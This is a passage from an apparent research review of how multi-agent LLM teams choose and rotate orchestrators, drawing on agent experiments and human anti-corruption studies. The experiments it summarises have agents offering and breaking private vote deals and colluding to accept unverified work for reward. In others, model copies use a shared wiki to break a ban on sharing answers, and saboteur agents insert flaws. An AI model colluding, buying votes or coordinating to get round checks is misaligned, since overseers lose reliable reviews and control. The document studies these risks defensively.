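Their proof that answers never get worse also makes the strong assumption that an agent, after reading several answers, always produces one at least as good as the best of them. They tested this by letting a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. On one set of contest problems, the weak model's accuracy rose from 3% to 54%. The stronger model had started at 70%, so the weak one must have rejected or misread some correct solutions. The assumption is a reasonable description of what tends to happen, but it does not always hold, so the proof does not rule out answers getting worse in practice.

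### Which votes software should count

Choosing the orchestrator is the clearest case for using ordinary software. If the refund team wants a rota or a lottery, the agents have nothing to discuss. If it wants an election, each agent can submit one name in a fixed format, and the software can count the names and break ties by a rule the designer wrote in advance. The agents can't end up with two orchestrators, but they may still elect a bad one, a risk studied more directly in experiments with elected managers in social games.

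Software should also count the yes-or-no votes on merges and on the plan. It should tie each vote to one version of the text, so that a vote on one draft can't be counted toward another. Each agent should have one vote, whatever its reputation or stated confidence. If the team ever weights votes, someone outside the team should set the weights and cap the combined share that any three agents can hold.

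Discussion is most useful before the vote, when the agents have different information. If the worker that changes the database finds that the new refund table breaks an old report, the others can't take this into account unless it tells them. But the software should record each agent's view before the discussion starts. If the majority view then changes, the team can require the new majority to hold for a second round, as Aegean does, or ask a human to review what caused the change.

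Finally, every vote needs a deadline and a default. Agents that negotiate in prose may never agree, and a saboteur can try to prevent agreement. If the refund team's deadline passes without five approvals, the software can leave the code unmerged and pass the turn to the next agent on the rota. After a second failure, it should call a human.

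## Experiments comparing fixed, elected and rotating managers

Only one experiment with language models seems to have directly compared fixed, elected and rotating managers. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found small differences between the three, and their ranking changed with the measure.

### The Hierarchical Game

Their experiment, the Hierarchical Game, has five agents and lasts 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the agents. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens. But an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes, so it always earns 13.6 more by giving nothing than by giving all 20. If all five agents give nothing, each ends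 the round with 20.

One agent is the manager. It plays like the others, but it also sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round, it can spend up to ten tokens on punishments and ten on rewards, all from its own earnings. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from another agent, and each token spent on rewards gives another agent three. Five tokens of punishment take 15 from a free rider, slightly more than it gained, so the manager can deter two free riders per round.

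A fixed manager keeps the role for all 20 rounds. Under rotation, the role passes to the next agent after every round, so each agent leads four times. Under elections, the group votes every five rounds. The incumbent defends its record, the candidates make speeches and may send voters private offers, and the agent with the most votes wins. Incumbents can stand again and vote for themselves.

Seyedin and colleagues used six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. When they compared fixed, elected and rotating managers, all five agents in a group were copies of one model, so rotation only replaced the manager with another copy of the same model. The experiment can therefore show how short terms affect a manager's incentives, but not whether rotation limits the damage from a bad manager.

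### Cooperation and earnings disagree

Seyedin and colleagues report that agents cooperated most under fixed managers, less under elected ones and least under rotating ones. They count an agent as cooperating if it contributes anything, so one token counts as much as 20. The ranking probably depends mostly on Qwen, which cooperated 56% to 76% of the time, depending on the kind of manager. In a related test with elected managers, the other five models cooperated at least 96% of the time, which leaves little room for a difference.

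Earnings give a different picture. This table shows how many tokens the average agent gained over a game:

| Model | Fixed | Elected | Rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 340 | 334 | 340 |
| Grok | 330 | 310 | 309 |
| Gemini | 323 | 328 | 326 |
| DeepSeek | 310 | 296 | 305 |
| GPT-4o | 279 | 270 | 305 |
| Qwen | 227 | 230 | 209 |
| Average of the six | 301.5 | 294.7 | 299.0 |

Only for Grok did the arrangements rank in the same order by earnings as by cooperation. GPT-4o's groups earned 13% more under rotation than under elections, while Qwen's earned 9% less. On average, earnings under the best and worst arrangements differed by about 2%.

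A difference that small could easily be chance. The main text gives five games per set-up, an appendix gives two to five, and neither reports how much results varied between games. Two of the experiments included groups with no manager and no communication. In those groups, DeepSeek cooperated 64% of the time in one experiment and 97% in the other, while Gemini cooperated 96% and 55.5% of the time. If the same conditions can produce gaps that large, the data can't support a ranking of the three kinds of manager.

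The benefit of having any manager is also uncertain. Seyedin and colleagues report that cooperation among Grok agents rose from 16% to 100% when a manager could punish them. But the agents in the managed groups could also talk to each other, unlike those in the 16% group. Grok agents that could talk but had no manager cooperated 95% of the time. Qwen agents cooperated 62% of the time in that condition, within the range for Qwen's managed groups.

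Another experiment put a fixed manager from one model in charge of four workers from another. Claude workers contributed 19.9 tokens a round under a Grok manager but only 10.0 under a Qwen manager. Groups of Claude agents that could talk but had no manager also contributed 19.9, so the Qwen manager may have been worse than none. Each pairing played only two games. If the result holds up, rotating the role among different models would reduce contributions whenever a weak manager's turn came. The experiments didn't test this, since the groups that mixed several models as equals had either an elected manager or none.

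### Why the incumbent kept winning

Elections almost never changed the manager. Groups made up of copies of one model kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in four of 48. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to the other agents splitting their votes. If three of the five agents each vote for themselves, the incumbent can win with its own vote and one other.

But self-voting alone can't explain the result. If all five agents voted for themselves, the game would break the tie at random, and the incumbent would be re-elected only one time in five. Incumbents must usually have had at least one extra vote. They may have earned it with rewards, or the voters may have preferred to keep the manager they knew.

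The voters also had little reason to want a change. Replacing one copy of a model with another gains almost nothing, and the mixed groups were already cooperating 99% to 100% of the time. All four changes in the mixed groups passed the role between Claude and Grok, the two models whose own groups earned the most under a fixed manager. Seyedin and colleagues call this power oscillation, but the voters may have been choosing between two good managers. The experiment did not test whether agents would vote out a bad manager, because it never gave them one.

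They also conclude that diversity seems necessary for leadership to change. The evidence for this is weak. If groups of copies replaced their managers at the same 8.3% rate as mixed groups, they would have about a 10% chance of going 27 elections without a change.

The refund team could avoid a split opposition by first holding a yes-or-no vote on whether the current orchestrator should stay. If most agents vote no, the incumbent can't stand in the election that follows. Seyedin and colleagues recommend term limits. A rota is a very strict term limit, and it removes the incumbent without requiring the other agents to agree on a replacement.

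### Votes for sale

In one experiment with elected managers, paying the manager five extra tokens per round led models to offer private deals more often. Without this salary, only Claude and Qwen offered deals, at rates of 20.0 and 12.0 per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round). With it, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26.0, and Gemini (7.2), DeepSeek (4.2) and Grok (1.4) also offered deals. GPT-4o offered none in either case.

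Both sides kept 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from offer to outcome. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%.

Not every message labelled a "deal" was corrupt. In one, a Claude candidate promised to reward agents that cooperated and asked for a vote, as honest candidates also do. Software labelled the messages, and nobody had yet checked its labels against human judgement. The spread of offers to three more models is still a warning, because a test without a salary would not have revealed it.

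Agents can't buy votes if a rota or a software-run lottery picks the orchestrator. If the refund team prefers elections, the shop shouldn't give the orchestrator extra credit for holding the role, since that would work like a salary. The vote-counting software could also keep votes secret, so candidates can't check whether agents voted as promised.

### Agents that vote with their own kind

Agents may also divide into camps for no practical reason. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents to elect a leader, though no agent had a stake in who won. Each group mixed three to five model families. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded if one candidate won at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds.

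Groups in which agents could see each other's model family took about 40% more rounds and generated about 80% more text than groups without these labels. Their success rate was 4% lower with nine agents and about 15% lower with 12 or 25. Agents tended to side with others that had the same label, even when the labels were false. They also formed camps when the researchers replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral.

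Seyedin and colleagues, by contrast, found that revealing model names changed nothing. The two results are compatible, because each agent in their mixed groups came from a different model family and so could not favor another from its own. They also measured cooperation, which was already close to 100%. Favoritism could arise in the refund team if, for example, three of its seven agents ran on one model and four on another, which is a further reason to leave model names off the ballot.

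In some tasks, it may not matter much which agent is elected. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes teams of robots that elect a leader at the start of a task and keep that leader until the end. When the researchers replaced half of the votes with random ones, the success rate barely changed in tasks where conditions stayed the same. But an attacker would use that many votes to install a harmful leader, whereas random votes tend to produce an arbitrary one.

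### Elections as insurance

Elections did better in a game where the possible leaders differed sharply in character. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents share a limited resource, such as fish in a lake. In each cycle, every agent privately decides how much to take. The remaining stock then multiplies by a random factor between one and three, up to a limit of 100 units. The game ends after six cycles, or earlier if the stock falls below five units.

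With eight agents and an average factor of two, each can take 6.25 units from a full lake and the stock will still recover completely. The leader proposes a policy for the cycle, sees how much each agent took and reports to the group. It can't punish anyone, so it has less power than the manager in the Hierarchical Game.

The researchers gave each potential leader a character by prompt. Altruistic leaders put the group's gain ahead of their own, while prosocial ones looked mainly to the group's. Individualistic leaders pursued their own gain, and competitive ones also tried to reduce everyone else's. In the groups with elections, four of the eight agents were candidates and the other four voted before every cycle. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty:

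| Leader | Total taken by the group | Average cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 |
| Elected | 178.6 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 |
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 |

Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders took 16.7% more than groups with fixed ones. But Faulkner and colleagues calculated the result for fixed leaders by averaging the four characters, as if the designer had picked a leader at random. A designer who could recognise a prosocial leader would have done better to appoint it than to hold elections.

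Elections therefore protect against a bad appointment but do worse than a good one. Their result was 42 units below the best fixed leader's and 77 above the worst's. If a designer's choice could turn out to be either prosocial or competitive, these figures imply that appointing a fixed leader is better on average only when the designer is at least 65% sure of picking the prosocial one.

Some of the difference between groups with elected and fixed leaders may come from the mix of agents rather than from the voting. A group with elections contained four agents with assigned characters, and all of them took fish whether or not they won. In a group with a fixed leader, only the leader had an assigned character.

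Faulkner and colleagues didn't test rotation, but their results suggest that it would protect groups less well than elections in this game. Rotating through all four characters would guarantee the competitive agent a term. Groups with a competitive leader survived an average of 1.1 cycles, so a single term might be enough to empty the lake. Voters could keep that agent out, and in groups with one candidate of each character, competitive candidates often received no votes.

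The voters could tell the candidates apart partly because each wrote a policy that matched its assigned character, but a saboteur would write whatever policy was most likely to win. The closest test allowed agents to lie and gave voters a poor choice of one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive candidate. With GPT-4o, these groups took an average of 121.9 units, barely more than the 117.5 for groups without a leader. Groups with the same choice of candidates but honest prompts took 170.7. Each figure comes from only ten games, and the pattern may not hold for other models. Groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents with honest prompts and the same types of candidate took 207.1, more than groups under any fixed leader.

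The best character traits for a leader also depend on the game. Faulkner and colleagues point out that in the game in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), where players maintain a shared colony, less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping the colony alive. One suggested reason is that selfish leaders pushed the others harder to contribute.

### Does the team need a manager?

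Rotating managers makes sense only if a team should have a manager at all. An early comparison, *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), found that teams with a designated leader were more efficient than disorganised ones. Evidence from 2026 is less favourable to managers.

In the Hierarchical Game, how much a manager helped depended on which models were in the group. Seyedin and colleagues removed the manager from mixed groups that had been cooperating almost fully. The group without Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, while cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five groups with Qwen. The researchers conclude that peers can restrain one uncooperative agent, which held when the other four agents were all Claude. But cooperation still fell by 13.5 points in a group of five different models where Qwen was the only habitual free rider.

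Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organising agents across about 25,000 task runs. Three of the main designs were:

- A coordinator gives every agent a role, and the agents then work at the same time.
- In a sequential team, agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it and chooses its own role.
- In a fully autonomous team, all agents choose their roles at once, with only a record of earlier tasks to guide them.

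An AI judge scored the results for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. On complex tasks with 16 agents, sequential teams scored 12% to 14% higher than teams with a coordinator, depending on the model. In a smaller trial, sequential teams scored 44% higher than fully autonomous teams. Less capable models needed more structure. Letting agents choose their own roles instead of assigning fixed ones raised quality by 3.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it by 9.6% with GLM-5.

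The sequential teams may have done better than the coordinator's mainly because their agents could read each other's finished work, rather than because of how they were managed. Agents under the coordinator worked in parallel and couldn't do this. A coordinator that read the first results before assigning the rest might close the gap. The tasks were also artificial, and no human graded the work.

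A sequential team may also be fragile. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a faulty agent did far more damage to similar chains of agents than to hierarchies. When Dochkina removed agents, including the best-connected ones, from other kinds of team, quality recovered within one step, but a team can handle a missing agent much more easily than one that keeps giving it false information.

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, isolated the manager's power to reject work and order a revision. Teams wrote business reports on 43 laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same models in the same roles. In some teams the manager could only comment, while in others it could send work back for revision, at most twice per report.

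Five AI judges gave slightly higher scores to reports from teams whose manager could only comment, by about 0.09 points on a five-point scale for both usefulness and clarity. Teams whose manager had more authority used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and showed no clear preference.

The revisions seem to have caused the difference. The first drafts under the stronger manager were statistically indistinguishable from the other teams' reports in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could", but the final reports contained 53% more of those words. Writers who had to revise typically kept 88% of the old draft, softened its claims and added qualifications. In the 11 cases where the manager never used its power to reject work, the reports were no worse.

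Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should have this power only where it can verify the work. Their experiment tests the case where the manager can't verify the work, but it provides little evidence about the case where it can, because nearly every report got the checkable facts right and the managers had almost nothing to correct. Geng and Neubig's results fit the rule in that second case, since their manager's code reviews raised the share of tests passed.

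If the power to reject work causes the harm, changing who holds it won't help. Rotation could add to the harm, because each new orchestrator might request another revision based on its own criteria. The refund team could instead let the orchestrator send work back only when a test fails or a required part is missing.

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) examines whether it matters if workers know they have an orchestrator. The experiment had 365 runs, each with five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a visible leader, some had none, and some had an orchestrator whose edits appeared to the other agents as "Team policy has been updated".

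Fukui reports that teams with a hidden orchestrator were more "dissociated". This unusual measure adds the share of an agent's actions that were private monologue to a count of protective words, then subtracts a count of sexual words. Hidden orchestrators spent 44% of their actions on monologue, compared with 11% for their workers. The orchestrators' prompt may explain much of this difference, because it told them that the others couldn't directly see what they said.

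In a separate task, the teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every team found at least one error, whether or not it had a hidden orchestrator. Fukui argues that this result masks a risk inside the agents. A simpler reading is that the task was too easy to show any difference.

### Rotation against a saboteur

None of these experiments puts a hidden saboteur among rotating managers and gives the team real work to do, and there seems to be no published study that does. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* comes close because it has both rotating leaders and dishonest agents, but it only simulates the rotation and uses exam questions. *TAMAS* (2025) tests attacks on three kinds of team, including one with a central orchestrator and one in which agents take turns in a fixed order. In the turn-taking team, as in the AutoGen set-up that Triedman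 and colleagues attacked, agents take turns contributing, but the power to plan and assign work does not rotate.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Teams like the refund team would build the same software under a fixed, an elected or a rotating orchestrator, with one agent secretly instructed to insert a flaw. One set of teams would have the same tests and votes on merges, and a second set would have neither, to separate the effect of rotation from that of the checks. Some attacks should need only one merge and others several terms in a row, because rotation should have opposite effects on the two. The researchers should also vary how much of an agent's notes carries over at each handover, and test both teams made up of copies of one model and teams that mix different models.

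Comparing kinds of orchestrator would take many more runs than the Hierarchical Game used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in successful attacks from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 290 runs for each kind. With only five runs, an attack that works 30% of the time would have about a one in six chance of failing every time, which would make the team look perfectly safe.

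## Does replacing a member end collusion? Evidence from people and AI agents

Among people, changing partners often reduces corruption, because a corrupt deal depends on the partners meeting again. But in the first experiment to replace a colluding language-model agent, the agent that stayed usually kept breaking the rule, and its new partner often joined in while breaking it was still rewarded.

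### Why corrupt partners need to meet again

No court enforces a bribe. An official who has taken the money can refuse the favour, and the briber can't sue. The official's main reason to keep the bargain is the prospect of more bribes. In its simplest form, the bargain holds only if

*g* < *L* × *M*

where *g* is what a partner gains by cheating once, *L* is what it loses at each later meeting if the other partner stops cooperating, and *M* is the expected number of later meetings. Rotation lowers *M*.

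Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, designed a game that quantifies this temptation. A firm can offer an official between one and nine talers, the game's currency, and the official receives three times what the firm pays. The official then makes either an honest decision or a manipulated one that favours the firm. With no bribe and an honest decision, each gets 36 talers. With a bribe of six and a manipulated decision, each gets 48. But an official who accepts that bribe and then decides honestly gets 54, leaving the firm with 28.

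The official gains six talers by cheating. If the firm responds by never bribing that official again, the official loses 12 talers at every later meeting, the difference between 48 and 36. Suppose the official expects three more rounds. An official who always faces the same firm would lose 36 talers, more than the six gained. One who faces that firm only one time in seven would lose an average of 3/7 × 12, or 5.1 talers, which is less than the six gained, so cheating is profitable. A firm that expects this has no reason to offer the bribe.

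The table shows the expected loss from cheating for two project lengths, assuming a project has the same chance of ending after every round. Cheating is profitable only where the expected loss is below six talers.

| How often the same partners meet | Three more rounds expected | Ten more rounds expected |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 36 | 120 |
| One round in seven, at random | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| Every seventh round, in a fixed order | 1.8 | 12.6 |

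Rotating among seven partners ends the collusion in a short project but not in a longer one, where the same partners will probably meet again often enough to make honesty between them worthwhile. A fixed order prevents collusion better than a lottery here, since the project may well end before the same pair's next turn.

All this assumes that only the cheated partner retaliates. If partners tell each other who keeps promises, anyone who cheats one partner loses future bribes from all of them, and rotation makes much less difference. In the refund team, an orchestrator might record in the shared notes which reviewers are "easy to work with", so the next orchestrator would know whom to approach.

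### Bribery experiments with changing partners

Abbink had 18 people in each session, most of them students, play the game for 30 rounds. Half played firms and half played officials, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. A manipulated decision cost each of the 16 players outside the pair three talers, and every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both partners would lose all their earnings.

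Some pairs stayed together throughout, while the other players changed partners at random every round. Changing partners cut firms' average bribe from 2.93 talers to 1.65 and the share of manipulated decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour.

Some bribery survived. Players who cared only about their earnings in the current round would neither have paid a bribe nor granted a favour, so some people evidently repay strangers. Each firm met one of only three officials, so it faced the same one about a third of the time, but the players couldn't recognise each other. Agents on a rota usually know each other's names, so Abbink's version of rotation is stronger than most agent teams could achieve.

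In later experiments, rotation also changed what officials did, but its effect on the people bribing them was less clear. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours when partners changed. German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes, while the effect on Chinese firms wasn't statistically significant. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions.

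### Networks that outlast a posting

Real corruption often involves more than two people. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of research on customs services, describes several ways people have gotten around rotation. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted when officers moved to other border crossings. A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold criminal groups the secret rotation schedule. In Benin, officers paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then took more bribes, partly to recover the cost.

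The review also describes an economic model in which rotation can increase corruption. Clients may not find it worthwhile to befriend every new official, but an intermediary who stays in place can befriend each one and sell the connection to many clients. In an agent team, a worker that briefs every incoming orchestrator could act as such an intermediary. In the model, rotating officials often enough discourages intermediaries, but rotating orchestrators that often would also leave an honest one little time to learn the job.

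*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) describes a corrupt network that recovered at Madagascar's main port. The port's rules required software to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, but about 10% were assigned in violation of this rule. Certain inspectors kept getting declarations from certain brokers, who handle importers' paperwork. The inspectors cleared those declarations faster and were less likely to report fraud. The scheme cost about 3% of the tax collected at the port.

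When an outside organisation took over the random draw, the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. The new draw was fair, but a few months later customs IT staff found a way to keep some declarations out of it. They withheld 7.2% of all declarations, and a disproportionate share of these went to inspectors who had previously worked suspiciously often with the same brokers. If the refund team draws its orchestrators or reviewers by lot, its software should also block any merge that hasn't been through the draw.

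### When a successor will check the work

Rotation can also change behaviour before anyone leaves. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008; journal version 2010) studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina. The officers arranged loans to companies and rated each company's risk of default, so a bad rating could reflect badly on the officer who had arranged the loan. The bank's policy was to give each company a new officer after about three years.

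During the first two years, the ratings became too optimistic and less useful. In the third year, as their replacement approached, officers reported more bad news. Hertzberg and colleagues compared companies rated 1, the safest grade, with companies rated 2, after adjusting for other banks' ratings. When they used ratings from the end of the second year, the two groups were equally likely to default. When they used ratings from the end of the third year, the groups' likelihood of default differed by 28 percentage points.

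Officers' ratings improved in the same way even when the bank didn't replace them, so expecting a successor was enough. Risk scores that a computer calculated from the same companies' accounts showed no such pattern. Officers had good reason to report problems themselves, because downgrading a company in the third year led to a 15% fall in the number of companies an officer managed, while bad news that a successor exposed harmed the officer's career two to four times as much. Rotation had no effect on the ratings of the oldest quarter of officers, who probably had less need to prove their ability.

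This case involves no corrupt bargain, and the threat of being found out works only on someone who cares about it. An AI orchestrator has no career to protect unless its designer creates something similar, for example by scoring it on what its successor discovers. It is unclear whether such a score would make a language model report more honestly. The successor's role may carry over to AI more easily, because a new orchestrator didn't write the old plan and has less reason to defend it.

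Rotation is worthwhile only if the gain in honesty outweighs the loss of knowledge. Drexler and Schoar (2014) found in *Do Relationships Matter?* that when a loan officer went on leave, the officer's clients were less likely to get new loans and more likely to miss payments or default. The harm was smaller when the bank expected the absence or when departing officers had a reason to pass on what they knew. A World Bank article on the study reports that defaults didn't rise among clients of officers who resigned, probably because those officers had time to brief their replacements.

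Expecting to be replaced can also lead to worse work. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied one-year loans to Indian farmers who kept no financial records. This bank, too, moved its officers after about three years. The probability of default was 10% higher for loans made in an officer's last six months than for earlier ones, 18% higher for the last three months and 22% higher for the last month. Loans due to pass to a successor also did worse when the officer ended up staying, so the loss of the officer's knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that officers made less effort when nobody could later prove who was to blame.

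A successor at the Argentine bank could check companies' accounts and loan documents, while the Indian officers relied mainly on their own judgement of each farmer, which left a successor less to check. An orchestrator's work includes both kinds of information. A successor can rerun the refund team's tests, but it can't easily tell whether its predecessor thought hard about the plan. Handover notes would be easier to check if every requirement linked to the customer request or file it came from.

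### Two agents and a rule they can't follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang's *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026) introduced a game in which language-model agents often come to break a rule together. Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used the same game to test what ends the collusion, and reports that agents colluded in 94% of runs across ten models.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes. Each episode goes as follows:

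1. Each agent tests a different short program and records whether it has a bug.
2. The agents exchange evidence in two messages each, with a limit of 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Each finds out whether it earned a reward and writes a private note for later episodes.

The rule lets an agent accept the other's work only after seeing the complete log of that work. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, which is always too long to show in full, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But a correct verdict earns ten points, and the work is usually sound, so accepting usually scores higher. Cahyono calls an episode collusive when both agents accept.

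This is a mild form of collusion, since the agents waived a check they had no way to carry out. In a small follow-up with one model, GPT-6-Luna, colluding agents gave 60 answers to an auditor and never lied to protect their partner. They accepted wrong work in only two of 27 cases in which the partner had admitted that the work might be wrong.

Cahyono used three models and let each pair play until both agents had accepted in two episodes. He saved 15 of these histories per model, 45 in all, and resumed each one under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs. The comparison was fair because every change started from the same histories. To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory, so that a fresh copy of the same model continued under the same name. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes after each change.

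| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Ten-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
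| Both agents replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. Once it had started, two of the models carried on almost unchanged even after being told that the reward had ended.

With the reward stopped, no episode counted as collusive after one agent was replaced, because both agents had to accept for an episode to count and the newcomers rejected everything. The agents that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference. If the refund team's code needed only one reviewer's approval, the remaining colluder could let it through alone.

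With the reward still in place, the newcomers learned to accept too. Cahyono counted collusion as having formed again if both agents accepted in at least two of five episodes. This happened in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with two of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and four of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run under both conditions.

Collusion also formed again in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model. Cahyono's results for the same mixes of models with two fresh agents add up to 38 of 90, so the reward alone would have produced more than half of the 69 cases. The experienced colluder accounts for the rest. DeepSeek newcomers joined in most readily.

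### Why the agent that stayed kept accepting

The repeated-game argument can't explain these results, because Alice and Bob had nothing to gain by betraying each other. An agent that accepts sound work earns ten points for its own correct verdict, whatever its partner does. Abbink's official gained six talers by cheating, and needed the prospect of dealing with the same firm again as a reason not to. Removing that prospect takes away the official's reason to grant a corrupt favour, but Alice never needed that prospect.

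Cahyono's explanation is that a colluding agent has learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, and this belief doesn't depend on the partner. People can also carry habits to a new post, and U4 cites a theory that relocated officials may spread their know-how there. But a person who moves loses the relationship that made the bargain safe, while a language-model agent that loses its partner can still read the full record of every episode, including its own reasons for accepting.

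Price-fixing is closer to a true bargain, since a firm can gain by undercutting its rival. Cahyono notes earlier work in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had adapted to its old one. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, three pairs of firms had settled on high prices. Both firms stayed in the collusive range in all 30 later periods if neither was new, but in only nine of 30 after one had been replaced. Newcomers started with even higher prices, so this wasn't a return to competition. Language-model agents also may not follow the logic of repeated games closely. In the Hierarchical Game, they broke most of their vote deals even though they stayed together for all 20 rounds.

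Cahyono tested the role of memory by removing parts of it when the reward stopped:

| Removed from both agents' memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Only removing every part ended collusion in all three models. Removing a single part ended it in one of nine cases, when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages. The right part to delete differed between models, so a designer can't count on knowing in advance which one it is.

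The length of an agent's memory also affected how long collusion lasted. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only the last two episodes stopped colluding immediately. Those that remembered five stopped gradually as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, while agents with a full memory still colluded in 72% of episodes up to ten episodes later. Limiting memory might therefore have some of the effect of a full reset, but the agents would also lose other things they had learned.

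Fixing the cause worked better than any penalty. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, then planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, about the same as agents with no memory of colluding. Accepting good work no longer broke the rule, so this tested whether the agents would use a proper check once they had one, and they did so at once, without anyone having to catch them first.

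These results may not hold for other kinds of work. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, they kept colluding in only one of 25 episodes (4%) after being told that the reward had stopped, compared with 56% on the code tasks. That test used only five histories. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

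Alice and Bob were equals, so applying the results to an orchestrator is an inference. An orchestrator assigns work and writes briefs, so it might spread a bad habit faster than a peer would. But a new orchestrator might also use its authority to correct the workers it inherits. Replacing only the orchestrator doesn't change the reviewer's memory. If the refund team's reviewer has got used to approving code without running it, the team should restart both sessions, stop scoring agents by the number of changes they get merged, and check that the reviewer can open the full test log. To limit the loss of knowledge, software could give the new sessions a list of finished tasks and test results instead of the old conversations.

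### Copies that coordinate without messages

Even a complete reset leaves one link between an old agent and a new one if both are copies of the same model. Copies tend to make the same choices, so they share errors and can coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can do this by picking an option that stands out, as when two strangers trying to meet each go to the main railway station at noon. According to Cahyono, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models of the same family more often settle on the same choice.

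Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested whether copies would use this ability to break a rule. Between two and 128 copies of a model took the same four-question quiz. Each copy's private notes contained the answers to two of the questions. The researchers had made up these answers so that no model could already know them. The copies could all write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or page list, so a copy could read a page only by guessing its exact title. The instructions banned sharing answers and did not mention that the other players were copies.

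Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on another copy's page and used it. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of cases with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. The refund team has seven agents, which is between the tested group sizes of four and 16. Between those two sizes, the rate rose from 37% to 62% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 73% for Gemma 3 27B.

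Mixing models made it harder for copies to find each other. Two copies of Qwen3-8B picked the same title 30% of the time and two copies of Gemma did so 64% of the time, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy did so only about 5% of the time. Even so, an even mix of 16 copies had a collusion rate of roughly 60%, just six points below the average for the two models on their own, because each copy could still find others of the same model. A rota that alternates between two models would have the same weakness, since every orchestrator after the second would be the same model as the one two turns earlier.

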